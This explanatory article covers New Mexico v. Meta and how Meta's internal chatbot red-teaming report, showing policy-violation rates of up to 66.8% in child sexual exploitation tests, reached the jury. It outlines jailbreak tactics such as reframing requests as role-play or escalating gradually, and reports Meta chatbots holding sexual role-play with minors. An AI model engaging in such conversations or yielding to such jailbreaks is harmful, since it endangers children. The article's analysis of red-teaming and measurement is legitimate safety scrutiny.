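# Meta's internal chatbot red-teaming records as evidence in New Mexico v. Meta

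## What was New Mexico v. Meta about, and what is red teaming?

In February 2026, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, heard the results of an internal test report from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In most of the tests, a Meta chatbot product had broken Meta's own safety rules. People disagree about what the report proved and whether its use in court will lead AI developers to test their products less or test them better.

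*State of New Mexico v. Meta Platforms* began as a case about social media. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, filed it on 5 December 2023 in a state court in Santa Fe. He accused Meta of exposing children to sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram, and of designing both platforms in ways that harmed young users.

### The 2023 complaint

The lawsuit grew out of an undercover investigation in which Torrez's office created decoy accounts for children aged 14 and under. *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (Poritz, 2026) reported that these accounts received sexually explicit images and posts even when they had shown no interest in such material. The office also ran a Facebook account for a fictional mother offering her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking, and the state alleged that Meta neither detected nor disabled the account.

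Digital Policy Alert's *New Mexico Attorney General's Office filed consumer protection lawsuit against Meta Platforms* summarises the allegations and does not mention chatbots. The state alleged that Meta knowingly exposed minors to child sexual abuse material, commercial sexual exploitation and trafficking, and that it built features such as infinite scroll, autoplay video and push notifications to foster addictive use. It also alleged that Meta misled the public about safety, in part by relying on a "prevalence" statistic that made harmful content look rarer than it was. Torrez asked for civil penalties, the profits Meta had made from the conduct, and court orders to stop it.

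Meta denied the allegations and tried several times to have the case thrown out. One of its defences was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The state had anticipated this defence. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the complaint deliberately targeted how Meta designed its products and what it told the public about them, rather than its role as a publisher of other people's material.

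That approach survived Meta's challenges in court. Meta moved the case to federal court in December 2023, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in February 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico v. Meta, Inc. and Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), the state court then refused to dismiss the claims against Meta and rejected its claim of immunity under Section 230, but dropped its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as a defendant. Meta tried again to block the claims shortly before trial, but Judge Bryan Biedscheid let them go forward at a hearing on 12 January 2026, according to KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation*.

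### What the state had to show

Torrez brought claims under two bodies of law, and they ask for different proof.

The Unfair Practices Act (UPA) is New Mexico's consumer protection law. A note in Justia's *2021 New Mexico Statutes* (2021) sets out what a plaintiff must prove in a misrepresentation claim:

- The defendant made a false or misleading statement or other representation.
- The defendant made it knowingly, in the regular course of business and in connection with the sale, lease, rental or loan of goods or services.
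- The representation was of a type that "may, tends to, or does" deceive or mislead someone.

Under that wording, a statement can break the law without proof that it fooled any particular parent. But the civil penalties section, reproduced by USLegal, allows penalties only for wilful conduct, up to $5,000 per violation. Biedscheid told the jurors to count violations by working out how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had been.

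Much of the argument at trial was therefore about whether Meta's public statements matched what its staff knew. Donald Migliori, a lawyer for the state, told jurors in his opening statement that Meta "clearly knew that youth safety is not its corporate priority". Kevin Huff, for Meta, answered that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said, according to Poritz. Internal documents matter a great deal in a dispute like this, whatever product they concern.

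Public nuisance is a much older idea. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid described it as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. The New Mexico precedents he listed involve a smoky junk yard, a noisy dance hall and a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater. Because the right must belong to everyone, pollution is not a public nuisance just by depriving fifty or a hundred landowners of stream water for their own land. It is a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a navigable river, so that nobody in the community can fish there.

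The state relied on both New Mexico's nuisance statute and common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Only the statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly and without lawful authority. Under either, Meta had to be a significant cause of the harm, but not the only one. The remedy is abatement, which means court-ordered steps to end the nuisance and repair the harm it is causing. Abatement addresses current and future harm, so Biedscheid considered only harms that were ongoing or highly probable. For example, a false statement that Meta made in 2019 and later corrected could support a UPA claim, but it would do little to show a nuisance in 2026.

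### Why there were two phases

The court split the trial into two phases. A jury heard the UPA claims in Phase 1, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, and Biedscheid alone heard the public nuisance claim in Phase 2, from 4 to 22 May.

Biedscheid said he kept most of the nuisance evidence out of Phase 1 to avoid confusing the jurors. They had to decide what Meta had represented to adolescents and whether it was misleading. Evidence about crowded hospitals and overstretched police across the state could have led them to decide instead how much damage social media had done to New Mexico as a whole. When Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim, he considered all the relevant evidence from both phases, so anything the jury had heard in February was also available to him in the summer.

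New Mexico won both phases, for a total of $942 million. This is separate from the $25 billion that another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in October 2026 for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, as Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. That order came from a different lawsuit with its own jury.

### What red teaming is

The report that the jury heard about in February came from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules so that its developer can find and fix its faults. AI companies borrowed the practice loosely from cybersecurity. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the field and concluded that significant questions remained about what the term covers and what role the practice could play in regulation.

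The testers may be a company's own staff or outsiders. Meta used employees, contract workers and external vendors to test Llama 2, one of its language models, according to *Llama 2* (2023). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ways of producing test prompts, the messages testers send to the system. People can write them by hand, or an AI model or a template can generate them in bulk. Often a team does both, writing a small set by hand and then using a machine to generate more from them.

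Suppose a company's policy forbids its chatbot from engaging in romantic role-play with a user who says they are 13. A tester might ask for it directly. If the chatbot refuses, the tester might present the request as a scene for a school play, or start with small talk and work up to it over ten messages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar range in the prompts Meta wrote by hand for a later model. In each category of risk, they ranged from direct requests to sophisticated "jailbreaks", which are phrasings designed to get around a model's safeguards. Meta also wrote borderline prompts that sound bad but deserve an answer, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend, to check that the model was not refusing too often.

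A grader, which may be a person or another AI model, then compares each response with the policy and marks it as a violation or not. The failure rate is the share of red-team tests in which the system gave a response that its developer's own policy forbids. (Meta's Llama 3 paper uses the term "violation rate"; researchers often say "attack success rate".) *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an expert would decide on a careful reading of the policy from what the grader in a given test actually decides, and calls the grader "often highly imperfect". Testers usually write down more than a pass or a fail. OpenAI asks its outside testers to document their findings, and Ahmad and colleagues list the usual contents of such a record: the prompt and the response, the category of problem, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose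 that level. These records are useful to engineers, but they are also a detailed written account of everything that went wrong.

A useful red-teaming exercise should find failures. For Llama 2, Meta measured how many prompts per hour each tester could write that drew a violating response. For one of the smaller models, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and repair, so by the end a tester still got a violation roughly every two and a quarter hours. New versions of the models also rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds, which is why testers have to keep inventing new ones. If a red team reports no failures, the system may be very robust or the team may not have tried hard enough, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

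The version tested also matters. Companies sometimes red-team a model before adding any safeguards, to learn how bad the underlying risk is. Ahmad and colleagues point out that such a version will not represent the safety of the product the company means to release. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, emphasizes imitating real attacks against a complete product. Such a test comes closer to what a user could encounter.

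### Why a failure rate does not measure ordinary use

Red teamers choose prompts that they expect to make the chatbot fail, which ordinary users mostly don't do. The failure rate they find therefore applies only to the prompts they tested, and estimating how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use requires further information.

In a hypothetical test, testers send a chatbot 100 hostile prompts and 40 of them draw a forbidden response, a failure rate of 40%. If one in every thousand real conversations contains a prompt like these, and the other conversations go fine, about 0.04% of all conversations will contain a violation. If one in ten does, the figure is 4%. The harm differs by a factor of 100 even though the test result is the same. However low the overall figure, the relevant number for a child who does send such a prompt is 40%, assuming that the test prompts resemble what children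 really type.

Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy to medical trials. The number of participants who survived a trial is a description of what happened, but concluding that the treatment will work for other patients is an inference that depends on who the participants were and what the trial measured. Similarly, a failure rate supports wider claims about safety only if the testers can say what population of attacks their prompts represent and whether the grading was accurate. The counting method also matters, because a tester who sends each prompt once will usually get a lower rate than one who sends it many times and keeps the worst response.

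Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Reports estimate the prevalence of rule-breaking content in ordinary use of its social media platforms. In its 2023 complaint, New Mexico argued that this metric was flawed and made the platforms look too safe. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in Phase 2, testified that the reports reflect Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. The number that New Mexico put before the jury came from tests designed to make a product fail, and neither it nor the prevalence estimate directly measures how often children come to harm.

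### The chatbots, and some courtroom terms

Meta AI Studio is Meta's tool for making personalised chatbots, which the company opened to the broader public in July 2024, seven months after Torrez filed his complaint. AI characters are Meta chatbots that, unlike a general assistant, take on a persona with a name and a manner. Meta paused teenagers' access to them in January 2026, shortly before the trial began. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) calls the tested product unreleased, which affects how much readers can infer from the results about any real child's experience.

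The state got the report through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant documents. In the autumn of 2024, the court granted the state's request for an order to preserve documents, and each side asked the judge to make the other hand over more.

Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University (NYU), then presented the results as an expert witness for the state. Ordinary witnesses mostly testify to what they saw or did, but an expert whose qualifications the judge has accepted may also give opinions about what the evidence means. The court admitted McCoy on 12 February 2026 as an expert in social media integrity systems, the tools that platforms use to find and limit harmful content and behaviour. He also testified about autoplay, endless scroll and notifications. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports a headline result of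 policy violations "up to 67% of the time".

A party that wants to keep such material from the jury can file a motion in limine, a request, usually made before trial, that the judge exclude certain evidence. The party might argue, for example, that the evidence has little to do with the claims or that jurors are likely to give it too much weight. The motion matters most when there is a jury, because a judge who sits alone generally has to look at the disputed material anyway to rule on it.

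## How did chatbot records get into a case about social media?

New Mexico's lawsuit was originally about feeds, recommendations and messages from strangers. Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024, after Torrez had already sued, so the state had to add them to the case. It did so in the second half of 2025, after news reports had drawn attention to how Meta's chatbots treated children and while the two sides were still exchanging documents.

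### The news reports of 2025

According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters. The Journal also found that the bots engaged in sexual role-play, including graphic descriptions of children's bodies.

On 14 August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz reported on an internal Meta document that set out rules for what the company's chatbots could do. The rules covered Meta AI (the company's general assistant) and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. They allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, to give out medical information that was false, and to help a user argue that Black people are "dumber than white people".

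Meta confirmed to Horwitz that the document was authentic. After he asked about it, the company removed the passages that let chatbots flirt with children, and later called the approval an error. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Edward Markey objected that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. He also cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

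The Journal's investigation showed what some of the chatbots would do, and Horwitz's showed what Meta had decided to allow. Neither could show how often a child had such a conversation. The rules also affect how to read a red-teaming result, because a chatbot that goes along with a romantic conversation with a child has not failed the test while the policy permits it.

Meta then tightened its rules so that its chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or engage them in romantic or sexualised conversation, and would direct them to professional support instead. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reported that Meta also limited minors to chatbots for education and creativity, cutting off their access to personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". Stephanie Otway, a Meta spokesperson, admitted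 that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes".

Torrez began to talk about chatbots as part of his case that same month. In a statement quoted in Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids online safety* (2025), he said his lawsuit described how Meta's "lax policies, algorithms, and AI chatbots" had made the company a marketplace for predators. Meta soon argued that chatbots did not belong in the lawsuit.

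### The fight over discovery

Axios noted in August that discovery had already ended in the large state and federal proceedings against social media companies in California, but would run until December in New Mexico. Torrez could therefore still request documents about Meta's chatbots, which had only just become the subject of a scandal.

Meta resisted the state's request for its chatbot records. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* describes two motions in which the state asked the court for help. The state alleged that Meta had refused to "fully produce" its internal chatbot records, which suggests that the company had already handed over some. The state also wanted testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's lawyers had interfered with internal research on young people's safety, but Meta had declined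 to consent to a subpoena for him. In emails that the state attached to its motions, Meta's lawyers replied that the records and testimony were irrelevant and went beyond what an earlier court order required.

In a filing on 10 October 2025, quoted in Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits*, Meta repeated that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the scope of the case. It added that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" because only two months remained before fact discovery closed and four before the trial.

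Meta had a reasonable argument that the chatbot records weren't relevant, since much of the original complaint was about predators reaching children through its platforms, and a child who talks to a chatbot isn't talking to a predator. But Meta put its chatbots inside the same apps that Torrez had sued over. If the company told parents that Instagram was safe for teenagers, a chatbot on Instagram that would hold a sexual conversation with a 14-year-old is relevant to whether that statement was true. The First Judicial District Court later described the evidence in Phase 1 as covering risks "existing on or created by" Meta's platforms, which is broad enough to include a chatbot on one of them.

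The argument about time is harder to judge from outside. A company producing internal records has to identify the employees who hold them, search their files and have lawyers review the results, and the other side needs time to read everything before trial. Two months is short for that. But the state complained that Meta had already refused to produce the records in full, so the state had evidently asked for them before October. If it had asked early, Meta's refusal would account for some of the lost time. The news reports don't give the date of the first request.

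Torrez won at a hearing on 7 November 2025. Axios reported that it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce, and no published account has since given the terms. The state had the test report by the time McCoy testified the following February, but it may have either asked for safety tests by name or made a broad request that happened to include them. Other developers would have more reason to worry about writing red-teaming reports if courts ordered companies to hand over those reports specifically than if the reports came out in a general search.

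Chatbots were not officially part of the California cases. Axios told readers not to expect evidence about chatbots, or questions to Zuckerberg about them, because those cases were about specific design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center, thought jurors would have chatbots in mind anyway. "The jury is going to inherently understand these companies are hurting kids" through AI tools, she said. Meta might have worried about the same thing in Santa Fe, where the jury would see the documents.

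### The internal messages

Both sides then asked Biedscheid for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on claims where the important facts are not in real dispute. Swift (2025) reported in *Meta hit with New Mexico summary judgment motion over kids' safety* that the state filed half a dozen motions in late November, setting out its evidence that Meta knowingly put children at risk for profit. Biedscheid denied all of Meta's summary judgment motions at the 12 January 2026 hearing that cleared the way for trial, according to New Mexico Political Report's *New Mexico AG's lawsuit against Meta heads to trial* (2026).

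Evidence the state had found about chatbots first became public two weeks later, on 26 January, in a court filing by the attorney general. The filing included emails and messages between Meta employees, which Reuters reported the state had obtained through discovery. Reuters did not report whether they came from the November order. Torrez argued in the filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's advice and declined to impose reasonable limits on sexual conversations between chatbots and children.

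The messages Reuters described date from January to March 2024, around the time Meta released the companions. In January, Ravi Sinha, the head of Meta's child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. He did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

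In February, an employee whose name is redacted in the state's filing passed on Zuckerberg's view that Meta should block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers and that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, however, he wanted the policy to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to rest on "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and he wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

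In March, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, saying the decision was Zuckerberg's. Work on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow under-18s to use also came up in the exchange. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried in an email that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. He asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for" and predicted a backlash.

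Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even the documents the state had chosen showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic characters. Benzinga (2026) reported that on 27 January he also wrote on X that the documents in Reuters' story contradicted its headline.

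The two sides were partly talking about different restrictions. Stone's account closely fits the February message, and the documents show Zuckerberg asking for a limit on explicit conversations with younger teenagers. But Stone's answer does not address parental controls, the clearest example of a limit that staff wanted and Zuckerberg reportedly refused. It also does not rule out chatbots that would hold romantic but not explicit conversations with teenagers. The meeting summary is less useful to the state than it first appears, because the "racier" conversations it mentions were for adults.

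None of the documents Reuters described came from Zuckerberg. The account of the parental controls decision is two steps removed from him, because it is one employee's report of what the generative AI group's leaders had said. The messages from Sinha and Davis are stronger evidence because they give the writers' own views and show that senior safety staff had put their objections in writing. Those written objections mattered for the UPA claims, which depended on what Meta knew.

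Torrez welcomed the argument about cherry-picking. He told News From The States that some of the most damning information would come from internal Meta documents that he said executives had buried. As an example, he cited a newly unsealed prediction by Meta researchers of around half a million instances of child exploitation a day, which had nothing to do with chatbots. Chatbots were a late addition to the case, and even in January 2026 most of the evidence was about the platforms.

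### Meta's request to keep chatbots out of the trial

By the time the messages became public, Meta had already asked Biedscheid to keep the whole subject from the jury. The state had obtained the documents by winning the discovery dispute, but it had no guarantee that it could use them at trial. A judge can order a company to hand over a record because it might lead to useful evidence, then decide later that jurors should not see it.

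Meta made the request in a set of motions in limine, which WIRED found in public court records and reported on in January. Forristal (2026), in *Meta seeks to limit evidence in child safety case*, summarised the list for TechCrunch. The company wanted to exclude:

- research on social media and young people's mental health
- stories about teenage suicides linked to social media
- any mention of Meta's finances
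- its past privacy violations
- Zuckerberg's time at college
- any mention of its AI chatbots.

Motions in limine are routine, and some of Meta's requests are easy to understand. Zuckerberg's conduct as a student has little to do with whether Meta misled families in New Mexico. But two legal scholars told WIRED that some requests, including the one about chatbots, seemed unusually aggressive. A party more often objects to a particular document, for example because it is misleading out of context. Meta's chatbot request would have kept out the test report, the employees' messages and the rules Horwitz had revealed, whatever the merits of each.

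The news coverage doesn't make clear how Biedscheid ruled on the chatbot request. McCoy presented the test results to the jury in February, so a complete ban cannot have been in force by then. Biedscheid may have refused the request outright, granted part of it, or put off the decision until the state offered a specific piece of evidence.

Judge Biedscheid's handling of other evidence helps a little to explain how the chatbot records got into the case. Swift and Hughes (2026), in *Section 230 plays differently in parallel Calif., New Mexico social media trials*, compared him with Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in a trial of Meta and YouTube that opened in Los Angeles the same week. Kuhl tried to keep out all evidence about content on the platforms and let the lawyers argue only about design features. She warned Meta against asking the head of Instagram about its efforts to reduce bullying, since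 the plaintiffs could then respond with evidence of harmful content it had failed to remove. Biedscheid was much more lenient. Over Meta's objections, he let the jury see videos that Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, had made while testing Instagram's safety features for teenagers. The videos included sexual material.

Biedscheid did limit what the jury could see, including during McCoy's testimony. Some older jurors had sent questions about basic features such as direct messages, so he let David Ackerman, one of the state's lawyers, record his own Instagram feed to show them how the app worked. The recording included a video about someone "grooming a 15-year-old". Biedscheid said that including it was "obviously dumb" and contrary to his earlier instructions on content. Ackerman apologised, and the jury saw an edited version.

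A judge who admits a lot of evidence but excludes particular items could easily have let in a chatbot test report without letting the state present whatever it wanted about chatbots. This is only a guess about his approach, because the disputes that Swift and Hughes described were mostly about users' posts and Section 230, while a chatbot's replies come from Meta's own system.

### The decision to allow recording

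The lawyers also argued about who could watch the trial. At a hearing on 16 January, Meta said that it had "concerns about folks coming in with cameras" and broadcasting the trial or certain witnesses' testimony. The state replied in a brief on 21 January. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico AG opposes Meta's attempt to limit public and media*, the state's lawyers argued that Meta had missed the deadline for asking to close the courtroom, which is at least 45 days before the proceedings. They also said that Meta had cited security worries for its employees and other witnesses without giving specific examples. They added that Meta should want the public to see the evidence if it believed the state was misrepresenting the facts.

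New Mexico's rules address Meta's worry about witnesses. According to the Second Judicial District Court's *For the Media*, a judge may stop cameras from covering particular witnesses, such as children and victims of sex crimes, and may forbid coverage entirely if it could harm the defendant's right to a fair trial. Nobody may film the jurors. Biedscheid could therefore limit the broadcast without banning it.

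In January he allowed the trial to be recorded. Courtroom View Network, a company that broadcasts trials, carried the testimony live and on demand. New Mexico News ran a public livestream with a warning that a black screen might mean the court had barred a witness or piece of evidence from being broadcast. Courtroom View Network's *Bellwether Meta Social Media Safety Trial Begins in New Mexico* reported that dozens of journalists around the country were following remotely, besides those who had crowded into the Santa Fe courtroom.

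Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) notes that the company's broadcast covered only what happened on the record with the jury present. Lawyers usually argue about whether jurors may see a document while the jurors are out of the room. If Meta's lawyers fought the chatbot test report then, or if Biedscheid explained why he was letting it in, viewers of the broadcast missed it.

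Reporters watching the broadcast of McCoy's testimony heard him present the results of Meta's tests and published the figures in their stories.

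## What did the test report show, and what does a 66.8% failure rate mean?

On Monday 16 February 2026, at the start of the second week of testimony, McCoy told the jury about a Meta document dated 6 June 2025 that contained red-teaming results for a chatbot product. Axios watched him on Courtroom View Network and published the failure rates for three categories of test:

- 66.8% for "child sexual exploitation"
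- 63.6% for "sex related crimes/violent crimes/hate"
- 54.8% for "suicide and self harm".

In every category, the chatbot violated Meta's content policies in more than half of the tests. Since these were Meta's own rules, the company could hardly argue that the state had held its chatbot to an unfair standard.

The category name "child sexual exploitation" describes the subject of the tests, and Axios did not report whether the testers posed as children, adults or both. The category would cover tests of how the chatbot responds to an adult with a sexual interest in children as well as tests of how it treats a child. Axios nonetheless opened its story by writing that Meta's chatbots fail to protect minors from exploitation "nearly 70% of the time". The second category combines sex crimes, violent crimes and hate in one percentage, so a reader can't tell whether the product handled one of them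 well and another badly.

McCoy also said, in Axios' paraphrase, that the chatbots violated Meta's policies almost two thirds of the time. The overall rate must be between 54.8% and 66.8%, depending on how many tests each category contained. If the three categories had the same number of tests, it would be 61.7%.

The report also predates Meta's August change to the rules that Horwitz revealed. If those rules covered the tested product, more of the same responses would fail under the current policy.

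### McCoy's role and opinions

McCoy studies computer science and co-directs NYU's Center for Cybersecurity. He also co-founded the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, now the Cybersafety Research Center, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the state hired him for the trial. He had no part in the tests, but read the June report because, as an expert witness, he had access to the documents Meta had handed over in discovery.

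He was not neutral about Meta. He, Laura Edelson and Arturo Bejar, another of the state's witnesses, had written a study of where Instagram fell short of its promises to protect teenagers, and lawyers referred to it during the trial. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *C4D and the Courts* says the attorney general's undercover investigators modelled their methods on the group's 2024 work with The Wall Street Journal. The group welcomed the verdict as a big moment for "the tech accountability movement".

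This history has little bearing on the percentages, because they came from Meta's own testing. It is more relevant to what McCoy said about them, because he had never worked for Meta and had to explain its internal document to jurors who knew even less about it.

Axios quoted two opinions he gave. One was that, given how severe some of the types of conversation were, this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to". That is a judgement about how bad the responses were, and someone could agree with it after reading a handful of them, whatever the failure rate.

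He also said that red teaming "should definitely" happen before a company releases a product to the public, especially to minors. Because he was a witness for the state, this sounded like a criticism of Meta. The report is dated June 2025, eleven months after AI Studio opened to the broader public. But that date doesn't show that Meta had done no earlier tests, and the criticism applies only if the tested product was already public.

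### Whether Meta had released the product

Meta had not responded to a request for comment when Axios first published the story, but it did so the same day. It said that it had decided not to launch the product because of what these tests found, and that red teaming does not reflect what users experience.

Axios then added Meta's statement and replaced its original headline, "Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots, per its own tests". The headline on Axios' site now calls the product "unreleased" and no longer mentions chatbots in general. NYU's short notice about McCoy's testimony still carries the old headline. Anyone who knows the story from that notice, or who read it in the first few hours, would assume that the figures described chatbots children were using.

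McCoy had given the jury a different impression. He said the document gave "outcomes of the product when it was deployed", and he spoke of Meta AI Studio, which was in the news as a public product.

Both accounts could be partly true. Companies often build new versions of products that are already available, perhaps with a different model or for a different age group. An internal report on an unreleased version of AI Studio might well use the name "AI Studio", and an outsider could take it for a report on the public version. "Deployed" is also ambiguous, because engineers use it for putting a system on internal servers, where testers can reach it. But Meta's statement may be narrower than it sounds. A company can truthfully say that it never launched a product even if it used the same model, with the same weaknesses, in a product it did launch.

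Meta is probably right that it did not release what it tested. It knows what it launched, whereas McCoy was working from documents. It also made a specific claim while on trial for misleading the public, when a false one would have done it serious harm. However, McCoy was under oath and had read the report, while Meta made its statement to the press. Axios changed its headline, but that is weak evidence for Meta because Axios may have just accepted the company's word.

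If Meta is right, it did what McCoy recommended by testing a product before release and withholding it when it failed badly. The 66.8% would then not be direct evidence about any conversation a teenager in New Mexico had. If McCoy's description is right, Meta had for almost a year been offering adults, and perhaps teenagers, a product that failed most of its safety tests.

Even then, it isn't clear how many teenagers could have used AI Studio in June 2025. In late April, 404 Media tried to open the AI Studio page from several accounts with minors' birthdates. Each got an error message, while adult accounts still worked. The block reduced the number of teenagers who could have used the public version of AI Studio, but a teenager who had lied about their age at sign-up would have seen what adults saw. Teenagers also had other ways to reach Meta's AI characters until the company paused their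 access in January 2026.

### What the public record leaves out

Neither the exhibit nor a transcript of McCoy's testimony about it appears to be public. The First Judicial District Court's judgment cites numbered transcript pages for his testimony on 12 and 13 February, so a transcript exists for those days, and presumably for 16 February too. Courtroom View Network lists a recording of the morning session on 16 February, with the state's witnesses. Meta's lawyers had the right to cross-examine McCoy and good reason to ask him which product the report covered, but no news story seems to have described their questions or his answers.

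As a result, several basic facts about the tests are unknown outside the courtroom:

- which product or version Meta tested, and whether its safety filters were switched on
- how many prompts the testers used, and how many of them were direct requests rather than elaborate jailbreaks
- whether they sent each prompt once or many times
- whether people or an AI model graded the responses
- whether Meta fixed the product and tested it again.

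The mix of prompts may be the most important of these, because plain requests and carefully built jailbreaks could produce the same failure rate in court. A chatbot that gives forbidden answers to two thirds of plain requests has barely any protection, and a curious 13-year-old could get past it by accident. If it refuses nearly all plain requests but gives in to two thirds of jailbreaks, it still has a real weakness, but fewer children would find it.

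### From tests to ordinary conversations

Meta's second point, that red teaming does not reflect users' experience, is correct as a claim about how often failures occur. Other developers had made this point before the trial. According to Fortune (2024), the AI company Anthropic warned that red teaming by experts often turns up isolated failures that don't necessarily reveal much about a model's safety in most real-world use. The point is more credible because Anthropic had no stake in this case. But Anthropic was describing isolated failures, and a product that fails more than half of its tests in each of the three categories has a more general problem.

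As an illustration, suppose that people have a million conversations with a chatbot that fails in 66.8% of conversations that resemble a test prompt and in no others.

| Share of conversations that resemble a test prompt | Such conversations per million | Violations per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 67 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | about 6,680 |

Neither share comes from Meta's data. But a million conversations is not many for a company of Meta's size. Zachary Ward, another of the state's experts, testified that New Mexico alone had 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024, according to the First Judicial District Court. If each of them had about five chatbot conversations a month, together they would reach a million in a little over a month.

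Even if we knew the number of violations, we wouldn't know how many children were affected. Sixty-seven violations could involve 67 teenagers who each had one bad conversation, or one teenager in distress who came back every night for two months. The second case may well be worse, but it wouldn't show up in an average over all users.

Meta holds the chat logs, so it can best estimate how often teenagers' conversations resemble the test prompts. The objection that "red teaming does not reflect users' experience" is a reason not to read 66.8% as a rate of harm, but without that estimate it is not evidence that the real rate is low. Biedscheid later concluded that misuse of the chatbots was foreseeable, but that does not establish how common it was.

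### How precise the figure is

The precision of the 66.8% failure rate depends on how many prompts were tested. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of prompts. If the category had 250 prompts, for example, the margin would be about ±6 percentage points, so the failure rate across all similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 73%. With 2,500 prompts, the margin would be about ±2 points.

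Meta can test on a larger scale than that. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that in August 2025 the company sent more than 45,000 prompts in a single round of tests on rivals' chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. Many of those prompts imitated children in crisis. With 45,000 prompts in one category, the margin of error would be under half a percentage point. But these tests of rivals' products don't show how large the June exercise was.

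The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, which red-team prompts often aren't. If testers wrote 25 prompts by hand and had a machine produce 100 variations of each, they would have 2,500 prompts. But if all the variations of each prompt succeed or fail together, the test has only 25 independent results, and the margin of error is about ±18 points rather than ±2.

Repeated attempts could make a much bigger difference than sample size. Suppose testers sent every prompt ten times and counted the prompt as a failure if any response broke the rules. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of drawing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is 66.8% when p is only 10.4%. A reader who assumed one attempt per prompt would think the chatbot broke the rules about six times as often as it did. The ten-attempt figure would still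 be useful, because a determined teenager can also ask ten times.

Errors in grading would also shift the figure. If a grader caught every real violation but wrongly marked 20% of acceptable responses as violations, a measured rate of 66.8% would correspond to a true rate of 58.5%. If the grader instead missed 20% of real violations and wrongly marked no acceptable responses, the true rate would be 83.5%. Testing more prompts would not correct either error, because the grader would keep making the same kinds of mistakes.

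These problems become harder when people compare failure rates. Chouldechova and colleagues used measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when attack success rates can be compared. They concluded that the evidence often doesn't support claims that one system is safer than another, because many of these claims rely on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons or measurements with low validity.

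In the June report, the product failed 66.8% of the child sexual exploitation tests and 54.8% of the suicide and self-harm tests. With 250 prompts in each category, that 12-point gap would be too large to put down to chance, though the 3.2-point gap between child sexual exploitation and the report's other category would not be. But the larger gap doesn't show that the product had better safeguards on suicide, because the testers may have written easier prompts about it, or Meta's policy may have forbidden less.

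For the same reason, nobody can tell from the 66.8% rate whether Meta's product was worse than a competitor's. That would require sending both products the same prompts, the same number of times, and grading the responses by the same rules. Retesting Meta's product after repairs would need the same care, because a much lower failure rate on the old prompts might mean only that its engineers had learned to block those particular prompts.

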